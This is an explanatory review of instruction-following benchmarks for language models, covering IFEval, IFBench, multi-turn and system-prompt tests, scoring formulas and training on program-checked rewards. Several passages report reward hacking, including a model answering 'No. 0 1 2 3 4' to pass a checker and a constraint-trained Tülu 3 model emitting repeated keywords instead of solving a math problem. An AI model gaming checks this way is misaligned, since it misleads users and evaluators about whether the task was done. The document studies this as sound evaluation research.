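# Instruction-Following Benchmarks for Language Models: Single-Turn, Multi-Turn and System-Prompt Tests

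## What instruction-following tests check and how they are scored

An instruction-following benchmark is a set of test requests for a language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots. Each request sets explicit requirements for the response, such as a length, a layout, a tone or a forbidden word, and the benchmark includes a method for deciding whether the response met them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, an early and still widely used benchmark of 541 short requests. It was designed to avoid relying on human graders, who are slow and expensive, or on grader models, which may be wrong. Many more benchmarks have followed. They differ in where the instruction appears, what kind of requirement they use and who or what grades the response, so two "instruction following" scores can measure quite different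 things.

### Requests and constraints

Suppose a user asks a model for a packing list for a walking trip in Scotland, and adds that the list should stay under 120 words, contain no commas and sound friendly. The packing list is the request, and the word limit, comma ban and friendly tone are constraints. Each constraint is one explicit requirement on the response. These benchmarks use "instruction following" to mean meeting the constraints, and their scores often don't measure how well the response serves the request.

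These checks don't measure whether the advice is good. "Pack socks and a big smile! Have a wonderful trip!" meets all three constraints but is useless. A list that gives bad advice, such as recommending sandals and leaving out a raincoat, can also pass. An excellent list fails if it contains a single comma.

Models can pass a constraint check with a useless answer. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave leading models requests from IFBench, a benchmark of program-checked constraints, with and without the constraint attached. Three language models rated DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request without its constraint 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the rating fell to 2.00, but the checking program still gave full credit.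 Across the models compared, those that met more constraints tended to write worse answers.

Correctness can also hold steady while instruction following falls. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) added between one and six coding-style rules to each of 500 small Python programming problems. As the number of rules grew, the share of programs that passed their test cases hardly changed, but the share that also followed every rule dropped sharply. Some benchmark makers deliberately separate the two abilities. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, avoided prompts that overlapped with other abilities such as factual accuracy.

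Safety is usually a separate matter. If a prompt asked how to make a poison in under 120 words, without commas and in a friendly tone, a model that complied would pass an instruction-following test. Other tests check whether it should have refused. The two overlap when a developer's standing instructions include safety rules, because a benchmark can then score obedience to those rules like any other constraint.

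### The same constraints in three places

A chat model receives its input as one sequence. At the front there may be a system prompt: standing instructions, usually from a developer, that the model receives before the user's first message. After it come user turns, which are the user's messages, alternating with assistant turns, which are the model's replies. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, write the input as

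$$x = (s, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{n-1}, a_{n-1}, u_n)$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $u_i$ is the $i$-th user turn and $a_i$ is the assistant turn that answers it. The model then writes $r$, its response to the last user turn.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *SysBench* that only marker tokens, short codes that show whose message is starting, separate a system prompt from a user message at run time. When they relabelled system prompts as user messages, the share of attention (the model's internal weighting of earlier text) on those words barely changed. They concluded that how well a model follows a system prompt depends mostly on how developers build the training data.

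In a single-turn test, the user sends the packing-list request and all three constraints in one message, and the model gives one response. In a multi-turn test, the user might ask in turn 1 which part of Scotland to visit and state the constraints as rules for every answer. Turns 2 and 3 are about trains and the weather, and in turn 4 the user asks for the packing list without repeating the constraints. In a system-prompt test, the developer of a travel app has put the constraints in the system prompt, and the user, who may not know about them, just asks what to pack.

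The same packing list would be a good response in all three cases. He and colleagues call the ability tested in the travel-app case system-prompt steerability, meaning how well a model obeys the standing instructions in its system prompt. If the app's user asks for a 300-word list, the request conflicts with the developer's limit, and the item then tests the instruction hierarchy, the rule that instructions from some sources outrank those from others.

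### Programs and judges

The word limit and the comma ban are verifiable constraints, which a short program can check exactly. The program searches the response for commas, counts the words and compares the count with 120. It always gives the same result for the same response, and anyone can repeat the test at almost no cost. Zhou and colleagues limited IFEval to 25 types of verifiable constraint.

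A program that checks responses by matching text can fail a response that follows the instruction. In one published example, the instruction is to end an email with the postscript "I do like the cake". Any reader would agree that a model that puts the postscript in bold has obeyed, but the asterisks that mark bold type break a simple text match, so the program records a failure.

No program can reliably check the friendly tone. It is a semantic instruction, a requirement about meaning or manner. Zhou and colleagues left out such instructions because the standard for a funny tone, for example, is unclear. Benchmarks that include them mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the response and decides whether it meets a criterion. The judge usually works from a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for that one test item. A rubric for the packing list might include whether the tone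 stays friendly to the end and whether the clothes suit October in Scotland. In the data that He and colleagues used to train their own grading model, one expert-written rubric includes whether the response recommends five to eight hikes in the Ozarks. Criteria like these also test part of the request itself, so the smile-and-socks answer would be less likely to score well.

A judge is less exact than a program. Harada and colleagues scored a set of program-checkable tasks twice, once by program and once with GPT-4o as judge. On tasks with five constraints, the program passed 57.4% of responses and the judge passed 81.5%. On tasks with more constraints, the program's pass rate fell to 21.3% but the judge's fell only to 65.7%, so the judge's scores hid much of the decline. Scores also vary between judges. When Xu and colleagues had three judges grade identical responses, a model's score moved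 by about 7 points on average depending on the judge, although the ranking of models stayed nearly the same.

Tests can combine programs and an LLM judge, using each where it works best. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), programs check formatting and wording, while GPT-4o-mini judges meaning and business or legal rules. The experiments in *VerIF* (2025) support this division because code was more accurate on constraints such as length and keywords, and an LLM judge on softer ones.

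### From verdicts to a score

Whatever does the checking, the result for each constraint is a yes or a no. Xu and colleagues' notation covers every setting. A task has $k$ constraints. Constraint $j$ enters the conversation at turn $t_j$, with $t_j = 0$ for the system prompt, and stays in force from then on. Its verifier $v_j$ equals 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 if it does not. The response passes only if every verifier returns 1:

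$$\text{pass}(x, r) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} v_j(x, r)$$

The packing list example has $k = 3$. In the single-turn version, every $t_j$ is 1 and $n = 1$. In the four-turn version, every $t_j$ is still 1, but $n = 4$. In the travel app, every $t_j$ is 0. A response with 110 words, no commas and a surly tone gets verdicts of 1, 1 and 0, so their product is 0.

These verdicts produce two summary figures. The task-level pass rate is the share of test items on which every constraint was met. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of individual constraints met across all items. The surly packing list counts as a failure in the first and as two out of three in the second. IFEval reports these figures as prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, and FollowBench, another single-turn benchmark, reports them as hard and soft satisfaction rates.

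Strict and partial-credit scores can differ widely on the same responses. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language benchmark of conversations 12 to 76 turns long, reports a strict score that requires every item to be met and a partial-credit score that weights items by importance. GPT-5.5, the best model on both, got 77.2% with partial credit and 41.1% on the strict score. Partial credit is better for finding out what went wrong, but the strict score is closer to what a user cares about, since one wrong amount or dropped safety condition may make a reply unusable.

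Much of that gap arises because probabilities multiply. If a model meets each constraint independently with probability $p$, it meets all $k$ of them with probability $p^k$.

| Constraints in the task | Each met 90% of the time | Each met 95% of the time | Each met 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 6 | 53% | 74% | 94% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 80 | 0.02% | 1.7% | 45% |

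A model that satisfies each constraint 95% of the time therefore scores 95% on a benchmark with one constraint per task, about 74% with six and about 60% with ten. Readers need to know the number of constraints per task before comparing task-level scores, even within one benchmark. AdvancedIF's three categories average 7.44 criteria per item for complex single requests, 6.08 for multi-turn conversations and 9.81 for system prompts. If every item had its category's average number of criteria, a model that met each criterion 95% of the time would be expected to score roughly 68%, 73% and 60%, even with no real difference in difficulty between the settings.

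Scores fall as the number of instructions grows. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of coding instructions, even the best models scored below 90% with a single instruction, and most leading models scored below 50% with three or more. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) added up to 160 program-checked rules to a short essay task, and the share of perfect responses was effectively zero from 80 rules onward for all five models.

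Harada and colleagues tested the assumption that a model follows each instruction independently of the others. They first measured how often a model followed each instruction on its own and multiplied those rates together. For ten combined instructions, this prediction missed the true task-level rate by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead used the rates at which the model followed each instruction alongside the nine others, the error fell to 2 points. Multiplying the rates is therefore accurate enough, but $p$ can fall as constraints are added. In an extreme case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a limit on line length in code 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time alongside five more.

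### Who writes the earlier replies

A multi-turn item needs assistant replies between the user's messages. With a fixed history, the benchmark's makers supply these replies in advance. For example, every tested model reads the same exchange about Scottish regions, trains and weather, and writes only the packing list. Alternatively, the tested model can write every reply itself, so by turn 4 it is reading its own earlier replies.

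*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn research, classes an evaluation as interactive if the next user message depends on what the model just wrote, and static if the transcript is fixed beforehand. Some benchmarks fall in between. In *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), the user's 50 messages follow a script, but the tested model writes all 50 replies.

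A fixed history makes testing cheaper and puts every model in the same position, but it also removes the model's own earlier mistakes, which can affect its score. Ye and colleagues ran 17 models on the same tasks, once with histories the models had written themselves and once with a history written by GPT-5.5. On tasks that depended on a casual early remark, such as owning a cat, the average score rose from 44.3% to 53.4% with the GPT-5.5 history, apparently because GPT-5.5's replies had restated the remark as an explicit condition. The gain disappeared when the researchers deleted those replies and kept only the user's messages. On tasks where the user kept revising figures, the score rose from 61.3% to 75.4% with the GPT-5.5 history and was still 75.1% without any assistant replies, which suggests that the models' own outdated summaries had been misleading them. Scores barely changed on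 a third group of tasks, where the model was supposed to refrain from acting. These results come from single runs scored by one judge, and some scores fell with the GPT-5.5 history, including Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which dropped from 78.6% to 66.3% on the early-remark tasks.

Qin and colleagues also found that replacing models' earlier replies with correct ones improved later turns, mainly where those turns depended on what came before. *CONFETTI* (2025), which tests how models call software tools during a conversation, similarly warns that a correct history can act as a set of worked examples and inflate scores on later turns. Evidence on rankings is less settled. In *TurnWise* (2026), histories from a weaker model changed absolute scores but usually not the order of models. *TurnFlow* (2026), which tested models acting as agents, found large effects in both directions when one model inherited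 a conversation that another had generated. Fixed-history scores are more reliable for comparing models that read the same history than for predicting how any of them would behave in a live conversation.

The last choice is which replies to score. AdvancedIF and ComplexIF grade only the final response, so a model can use a comma in the reply about trains and still pass if the packing list follows the constraints. SEQUOR's judge grades every turn against the constraints in force at that point, which shows when a model starts to break them. Scoring every turn also creates more chances to fail. Three constraints over four turns require twelve verdicts, and a model that gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, will complete the Scottish conversation without an error only about 54% of the time.

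## IFEval: single-turn prompts checked by short programs

Zhou and colleagues at Google released IFEval in November 2023. They chose its 25 types of verifiable constraint because they considered them either easy to verify or common in real use, and sorted them into nine groups.

| Group | Types | What the response must do |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Include given words, avoid forbidden words, or use a word or letter a set number of times |
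| Language | 1 | Use only the named language |
| Length | 4 | Keep to a number of words, sentences or paragraphs, or also start a given paragraph with a given word |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript, or leave a minimum number of placeholders in square brackets |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use bullet points, a marked title, highlighted passages, labelled sections or JSON (a data format that software reads), or pick one of the listed answers |
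| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request before answering, or give two answers with six asterisks between them |
| Letter case | 3 | Write all in capitals, all in lowercase, or with a set number of fully capitalised words |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase, or put the whole response in quotation marks |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Most instruction types have parameters. The word-count type, for instance, can set a minimum, a maximum or an approximate target, with any number. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and sets a limit of 487 words. A response of about a dozen words that gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 passes. It would also pass with incorrect details, because the program only counts words.

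### How the researchers wrote the 541 prompts

The researchers started from base requests such as "write an essay" and appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each. Random choice sometimes produces illogical prompts, such as a demand for five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they gave a language model a few worked examples, had it identify these prompts, and removed them. They used a similar method to reword the remaining prompts, because a model given only one phrasing may have learned that phrasing rather than the constraint. Finally, they read and edited the reworded prompts one by one.

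### Strict and loose scoring

Under strict scoring, the program checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, so the bold "I do like the cake" postscript fails. Zhou and colleagues therefore added loose scoring, in which the program also checks several edited versions of the response and accepts it if any version passes.

Three clean-ups produce the extra chances. One strips out the asterisks that mark bold and italic type. Another deletes the first line, which is often an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:". The third deletes the last line, often a sign-off such as "Hope it helps." The program tries each clean-up alone (three versions), each pair (three more), all of them together, and the untouched original, which makes eight versions. A constraint counts as met if any version meets it. If $v$ is the verifier for a constraint and $T_0, \dots, T_7$ are the eight versions of the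 response $r$, then

$$v_{\text{loose}}(r) = \max_{t = 0, \dots, 7} v\big(T_t(r)\big)$$

The cake postscript passes once the asterisks are removed. A poem that was supposed to be all lowercase, but whose first line contains a capital S in "Sure", also passes once that line is removed, because it has no other capital letters.

The clean-ups also let through responses that break the rule. Suppose the limit is 120 words and the model writes a 125-word packing list with ten words in the opening line. Removing that line leaves 115 words, so the list passes. Because of such false positives, Zhou and colleagues recommend the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

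The formula is also lenient because it checks each constraint separately, so two constraints can pass on different versions of the text. Suppose the prompt also requires a title, and the model puts a seven-word title on the first line of its 125-word list. The original has a title, and the version without its first line meets the word limit with 118 words. Loose scoring passes the whole prompt even though no single version meets both constraints.

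IFEval has four scores, because strict and loose scoring are each calculated at prompt level (the task-level pass rate) and at instruction level (the constraint-level pass rate). The 2023 baselines show how much these scores can differ for the same responses.

| Model | Prompt level, strict | Prompt level, loose | Instruction level, strict | Instruction level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
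| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

PaLM 2 S was a small Google model, and the researchers warned against comparing it directly with the far larger GPT-4. Today it is more useful to compare the scores within each row, because a developer could truthfully have advertised GPT-4 at either 77% or 85%.

### From 77% to the ceiling

By 2025, IFEval was saturated, meaning that leading models scored so high that the benchmark no longer separated them. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a prompt-level strict score of 95.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The next-best proprietary model in the paper scored 95.6%, a difference of two prompts out of 541. If the prompts were a random sample of possible requests, a score in this range would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the order of those two models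 means very little.

Small models have now reached the same level. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) gives an IFEval score of 96.66% for LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and fits in about a gigabyte of memory. Five other small models in the same comparison scored between 87.83% and 95.39%. IFEval scores at this level don't measure general ability. One of the five, Qwen3.5-9B, has more than five times as many parameters as LFM3-1.7B and scored lower on IFEval, at 92.08%, but it scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, by 80.40% to 63.37%.

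Developers don't always calculate IFEval scores the same way. In describing an earlier model on Ollama, a site that distributes models, Liquid AI explains that its IFEval number is the average of the strict and loose scores at both the prompt and instruction levels. For GPT-4 in 2023, that average would have been 81.3%, more than four points above its prompt-level strict score. If Liquid AI calculated LFM3-1.7B's 96.66% the same way, the model's prompt-level strict score is probably somewhat lower.

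IFEval scores also depend on test settings. In the LFM3 comparison, Qwen3.5-4B scored 92.52% and Gemma 4 E4B scored 90.02%. Hugging Face's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* reports 86.2% and 87.9% for the same two models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. That setting probably explains part of the difference. Qwen3.5-4B's drop of six points is larger than most of the gaps between the models that people use IFEval to compare.

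Some testers no longer use IFEval. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, includes IFBench but not IFEval in the list of current and retired tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. IFBench uses constraints outside IFEval's 25 types, and the same five small models scored only 38% to 62% on it.

### A program that always answers "AAA"

A system can score well above zero on IFEval without ever giving a meaningful answer. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, IBM researchers Zhou and Shbita (2026) report a score of 17.55 for what they call a model, which is a dummy that ignores the prompt and always outputs the same string, such as "AAA".

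The dummy scores points because many constraints forbid or limit something. "AAA" contains no commas, avoids almost any list of forbidden words and stays below any upper limit on length. Zhou and Shbita give the example of a prompt for a story from a man's perspective, with some conversation and no more than two uses of the letter i. The program counts only the letter i, so a response consisting of any other single letter passes.

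GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a leaderboard score of 19.72. It can write sentences, but on IFEval it scores only about two points higher than "AAA". The 17.55 for "AAA" was reported without specifying which of the four scores it is, so the exact floor is uncertain. Still, IFEval's scale effectively starts near 17 rather than at zero, and scores in the twenties are almost no evidence of instruction following.

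The result does less to undermine high scores. A fixed string can't produce four bullet points for one prompt and an answer in Korean for the next, so a model that scores 95% must be reading the constraints and acting on them. It could still be writing poor stories, since IFEval doesn't measure their quality.

### Faulty items

Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval's items before extending the benchmark and found a few errors that remained after the original hand edit. One prompt requires the character # at least four times, but the checking program could count only the letters a to z. Another requires the letter o at least six times, but the program's settings require fewer than six, so a model that follows the prompt fails. A third requires exactly six asterisks but shows seven in its example.

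One item requires the model to repeat a sentence word for word, including its commas, and also to use no commas. No response can pass this item under strict scoring, so a perfect strict score on the original 541 prompts is impossible. Loose scoring might pass a response, because the full text could satisfy the repetition check and the version without its first line could satisfy the comma check. A model that passes the letter-o item has disobeyed its user. Dong and colleagues corrected these items and used the corrected set for their results, including GPT-5's 95.9%.

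### IFEval++ and the ten-version test

Dong and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model that passes a prompt would still pass a slightly different one. Their pilot experiment used 48 IFEval prompts that set a word count. They varied each prompt to ask for at least, at most or around a given number of words, using every multiple of ten from 50 to 800. They then tested Qwen3-8B on all 10,944 resulting prompts. Small changes to the word count made a large difference. For example, raising the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" words, which makes the task slightly easier, could cause many responses to fail. Requests for "around" a given number were the hardest.

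They then built IFEval++, which surrounds each of the 541 prompts with nine close variants. A language model wrote the variants in three ways, three variants for each:

- Rephrasing changes the wording and leaves the requirements alone.
- Distractor addition appends a further compatible instruction, such as a rule about blank lines between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original constraints.
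- Reconfiguration changes a detail of the constraint, so "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". If the constraint has no detail to change, as with JSON, the task changes instead.

A second language model, given the checking code in its prompt, screened out faulty variants. It caught all but three of 3,000 test cases with deliberate errors.

The new metric, reliable@10, is the share of items on which a model passes the original and all nine variants. The researchers tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 with downloadable weights, and all did much worse on it than on ordinary IFEval. GPT-5 had the smallest fall, from 95.9% to 78.4%, and Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, from 58.0% to 22.2%. The headline figure of "up to 61.8%" is Qwen3-0.6B's relative drop, equivalent to a fall of about 36 percentage points.

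The 61.8% drop compares passing one prompt with passing ten, for the weakest model in the study, and two thirds of the variants add an instruction or change the task. Zhou and Shbita overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that rewording or reordering a prompt can lower IFEval scores by that much.

Any imperfect model will pass all ten versions of a prompt less often than it passes one, for the same reason that task-level scores fall as constraints are added. GPT-5's fall to 78.4% therefore doesn't by itself show that new wording confuses the model. If GPT-5 passed each version independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass all ten on only about 66% of items. Its actual score is higher, so its failures cluster on certain items.

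A control experiment by Dong and colleagues provides better evidence. They gave four models each original prompt ten times, with some randomness in the responses, and counted the items that each model passed every time. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten repeats on 85.6% of items but all ten variants on only 71.0%, and Qwen3-8B did so on 71.0% and 58.8%. Across the four models, the rate was 12 to 18 points lower for variants than for repeats, so chance alone doesn't explain the failures on variants.

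Rewording alone accounts for the smaller part of the unreliability that IFEval++ records. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and its three rephrasings on 90.4% of items, compared with 86.5% for the original and three distractor versions. The gap was wider for Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 88.9% and 80.0%. An extra instruction makes the response harder to plan even when it isn't checked, so part of the recorded unreliability is probably due to greater difficulty.

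The type of constraint matters even more. Dong and colleagues broke down the results of six strong models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and averaged them.

| Constraint | Ordinary accuracy | Passed all ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Title in double angle brackets | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| Postscript | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| No commas | 97.9% | 86.6% |
| Forbidden words | 94.3% | 69.8% |
| Number of words | 89.7% | 63.3% |
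| JSON format | 92.5% | 56.8% |
| All capitals | 79.7% | 38.7% |

A model can add a title in one place, but it has to control the whole text to write in capitals or hit a word count. It also reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that don't line up neatly with letters or words. Dong and colleagues suggest this as the cause, though they didn't test it. Models also differ a great deal on the same type of instruction. On word counts, GPT-5 fell only from 96.0% to 88.0%, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

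Rankings also differed between the two tests, with Gemma-3-IT-27B placing 17th among the open models on ordinary IFEval and 7th on IFEval++. A system prompt that gave the model a persona lowered the ten-version score by up to 8.2%, while one that urged the model to follow instructions did not improve it.

### How much a high score is worth

IFEval is still as cheap to run and as repeatable as it was in 2023. Zhou and Shbita argue that its prompts are unnatural and that its scores are little help in working out what went wrong, but they too describe its metrics as objective and reproducible.

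A low IFEval score is still informative. Dong and colleagues treat following simple format constraints as a necessary condition for harder kinds of instruction following, which seems right. A model that can't produce exactly four bullet points right after a short request is unlikely to manage it late in a long conversation. So IFEval remains a sensible first check on a new small model, or a model that a developer has just retrained and may have damaged.

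The reverse inference is much weaker, partly because models can be trained on similar prompts. Zhou and Shbita point out that a training set from the openly documented Tulu 3 project has the same structure as IFEval. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of IFEval prompts, excluding exact copies of the test items, and its ten-version score rose from about 35% to above 45%. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, slightly lowered the score. A score of 97% may therefore reflect a broad ability to follow instructions or thorough training on IFEval's 25 instruction types, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

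Such a score shows only that the model will usually obey a common formatting rule in a single, clearly worded request. A developer can catch many of the remaining failures by running the check before the user sees the response. Dong and colleagues simulated this by generating several responses to each prompt and counting the prompt as passed if any of them met the constraints. With three tries per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B scored higher on the ten-version test than Llama-3.3-70B did with one. This method needs a program that can recognise a correct response, so it helps little with constraints on tone or meaning.

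## IFBench: constraints the model has not been trained on

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tested whether high IFEval scores reflected a general skill or familiarity with the benchmark's 25 constraint types. It used IFBench, which keeps IFEval's method, including strict and loose scoring, but has a new set of constraints.

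### Fifty-eight new constraints

The researchers asked people outside the team which constraints they had tried on chatbots, and wrote others themselves to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only those that a short Python program could check. The final 58 fall into seven categories.

| Category | Constraints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 9 | Make every Nth word French |
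| Ratio | 5 | Write two statements for every question |
| Words | 13 | Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet, going back to A after Z |
| Sentence | 3 | Make each sentence a set number of words longer than the one before |
| Format | 14 | Nest brackets at least five levels deep |
| Custom | 11 | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order, one per line |
| Copy | 3 | Repeat the request with its first word changed, and don't answer it |

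The custom items are complete tasks, but the researchers added the other constraints, one or two at a time, to real user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used requests that WildChat's makers had not released publicly, so models were unlikely to have trained on them. A person checked that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about code makes no sense in a request for a summary. The researchers also tried to remove prompts where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both. The benchmark has 300 prompts.

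Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of IFBench's constraints may seem contrived, partly because a program had to be able to check them. Few users, for example, would ask for a packing list in which no two consecutive words share a first letter. But odd constraints are useful for testing whether a model can follow rules it has not been trained on, because developers are less likely to have included them in training.

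### Rewriting an earlier answer

IFBench also has a three-turn mode. For example, a user asks for a packing list without any constraints, an assistant replies with one, and the user then asks for it to be rewritten so that no word appears more than three times. The tested model sees all three turns and writes the new version.

The constraint in this multi-turn prompt is in the last user message, immediately before the response. The model has to change the form of an existing text while keeping its content. It could do this well and still forget a rule from ten messages earlier, so the prompt doesn't test whether the model remembers an instruction.

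Rewriting to meet a constraint can be much easier than writing under it from the start, though not for every model. After single-turn training of the kind described below, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% in the ordinary mode and 71.7% in the rewriting mode. The base version, which had not had the usual chatbot training, scored 55.8% in the ordinary mode and 50.0% in the rewriting mode.

### From below 50% to saturation

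Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench when Ai2's *2025 07 newsletter* (2025) announced it. An early Ai2 leaderboard shows how much scores on the two tests differed.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 95.0% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 52.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91.3% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85.6% | 37.3% |

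Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they learned its particular constraints rather than the general skill. The gap in the table doesn't prove this by itself, because the researchers also chose IFBench's constraints to be hard. For example, alternating words with odd and even numbers of syllables would be harder than avoiding commas even for a model trained on neither.

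Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained a model on IFEval's templates but took the numbers in the training prompts from a different range than the test's. For instance, the training prompts used limits of 20 to 40 sentences, while the test used limits of 1 to 20. The model consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's range or a wider one. If a model's performance depends partly on which numbers it was trained on, it probably also depends on which constraints it was trained on.

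Scores on IFBench rose quickly. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the Intelligence Index, the company's combined score for each model, because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine other tests in version 5.0.1 of the index and still puts IFBench among the additional evaluations, with 294 questions and five attempts at each.

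In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, about one question ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, which each scored 82.9%. Grok 4.3 and MiniMax-M3 were already available in June, so months of newer releases had not raised the top score.

IFBench has therefore levelled off well below IFEval's 96%. Its constraints may also no longer be new to a model, because Ai2 published all 58 with their checking programs, and developers can train on them or on similar ones. A score of 83% in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model handles new rules than the same score would have been in July 2025.

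### Training on the checker's verdicts

A program that scores responses can also supply the reward in training. Ai2 released 29 more constraints for this purpose, called IFTrain, along with a training method called IF-RLVR. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

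Pyatkin and colleagues took ordinary requests and added up to six constraints from IFTrain and IFEval to each. The model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the programs checked them. The algorithm, GRPO, compared each response's reward with those of the others in its group and adjusted the model towards the better ones. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and 2,000 training steps took about a day on eight graphics processors. The reward for a response to a prompt with $n$ constraints is

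$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the program's reward for constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. With both set to 1, $R$ is simply the number of constraints met. It does not depend on whether the response answers the request.

The researchers applied the method to Tülu 3 8B, Ai2's openly documented model with eight billion parameters, starting from a version already trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The table compares this starting point with the standard Tülu 3 release and the constraint-trained model. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge general answer quality, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

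| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Standard release | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| After constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

The paper's introduction lists the trained model's IFBench score as 45.9 rather than 44.6, and the early leaderboard lists it as 43.3. By any of these figures, the model improved substantially on constraints outside IFEval's list. The biggest gain was in the words category, from 7.0% to 48.1%.

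The training and test constraints partly overlap, however. Both lists include a rule that a given keyword must be a particular word of a particular sentence, and a rule that the first keyword must appear once and the second twice. Some of the gain on IFBench may therefore come from training on nearly identical rules.

The cost was a drop of 12 points on AlpacaEval 2. In a separate check, GPT-4.1 rated the responses as answers to the requests with the constraints removed, and it preferred those from before the training. One prompt shows how bad the answers could become. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. The user asks which price cut gives the highest profit. The answer is 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The constraints require at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, the word "interview"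 at least five times, and four other keywords. The trained model began like this and kept going:

> **Call** **implement** **physical** **shoulder** **interview** **interview** **call** **implement** **physical** **shoulder**

The text contains all the required keywords and plenty of highlighting, and can reach any word count through repetition, but it does not help solve the problem. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the intended task.

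The early leaderboard had a similar problem, because a model could rank near the top and still be of little use as an assistant. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model that Ai2 had trained on constraints ranked second, above Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 53.7% on IFBench but 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3% on GSM8K. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low scores to its lack of general chatbot training.

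### Rewarding the answer as well

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a second reward from a preference model, which scores the general quality of a response. If $V$ is the reward from the checking programs and $S$ is the preference model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

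The threshold of 7 is roughly the preference model's average score. An answer that stuffs keywords now loses half a point, and a good answer that meets at least one constraint gains a full point.

This brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6, and the model scored 86.1 on IFEval. The paper describes the model as slightly worse at following instructions than the one trained on program rewards alone. That is fair for IFEval but understates the gap on IFBench, where it scored 30, less than five points above its starting score. The model had trained for only 1,100 steps, so longer training might have recovered some of the difference.

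Yoon and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same trade-off in Ai2's later OLMo 3 models. They compared three matched pairs of versions that Ai2 had released, from before and after reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks that included verifiable constraints. In all three pairs, the later version did better on IFBench's constraints but gave worse answers.

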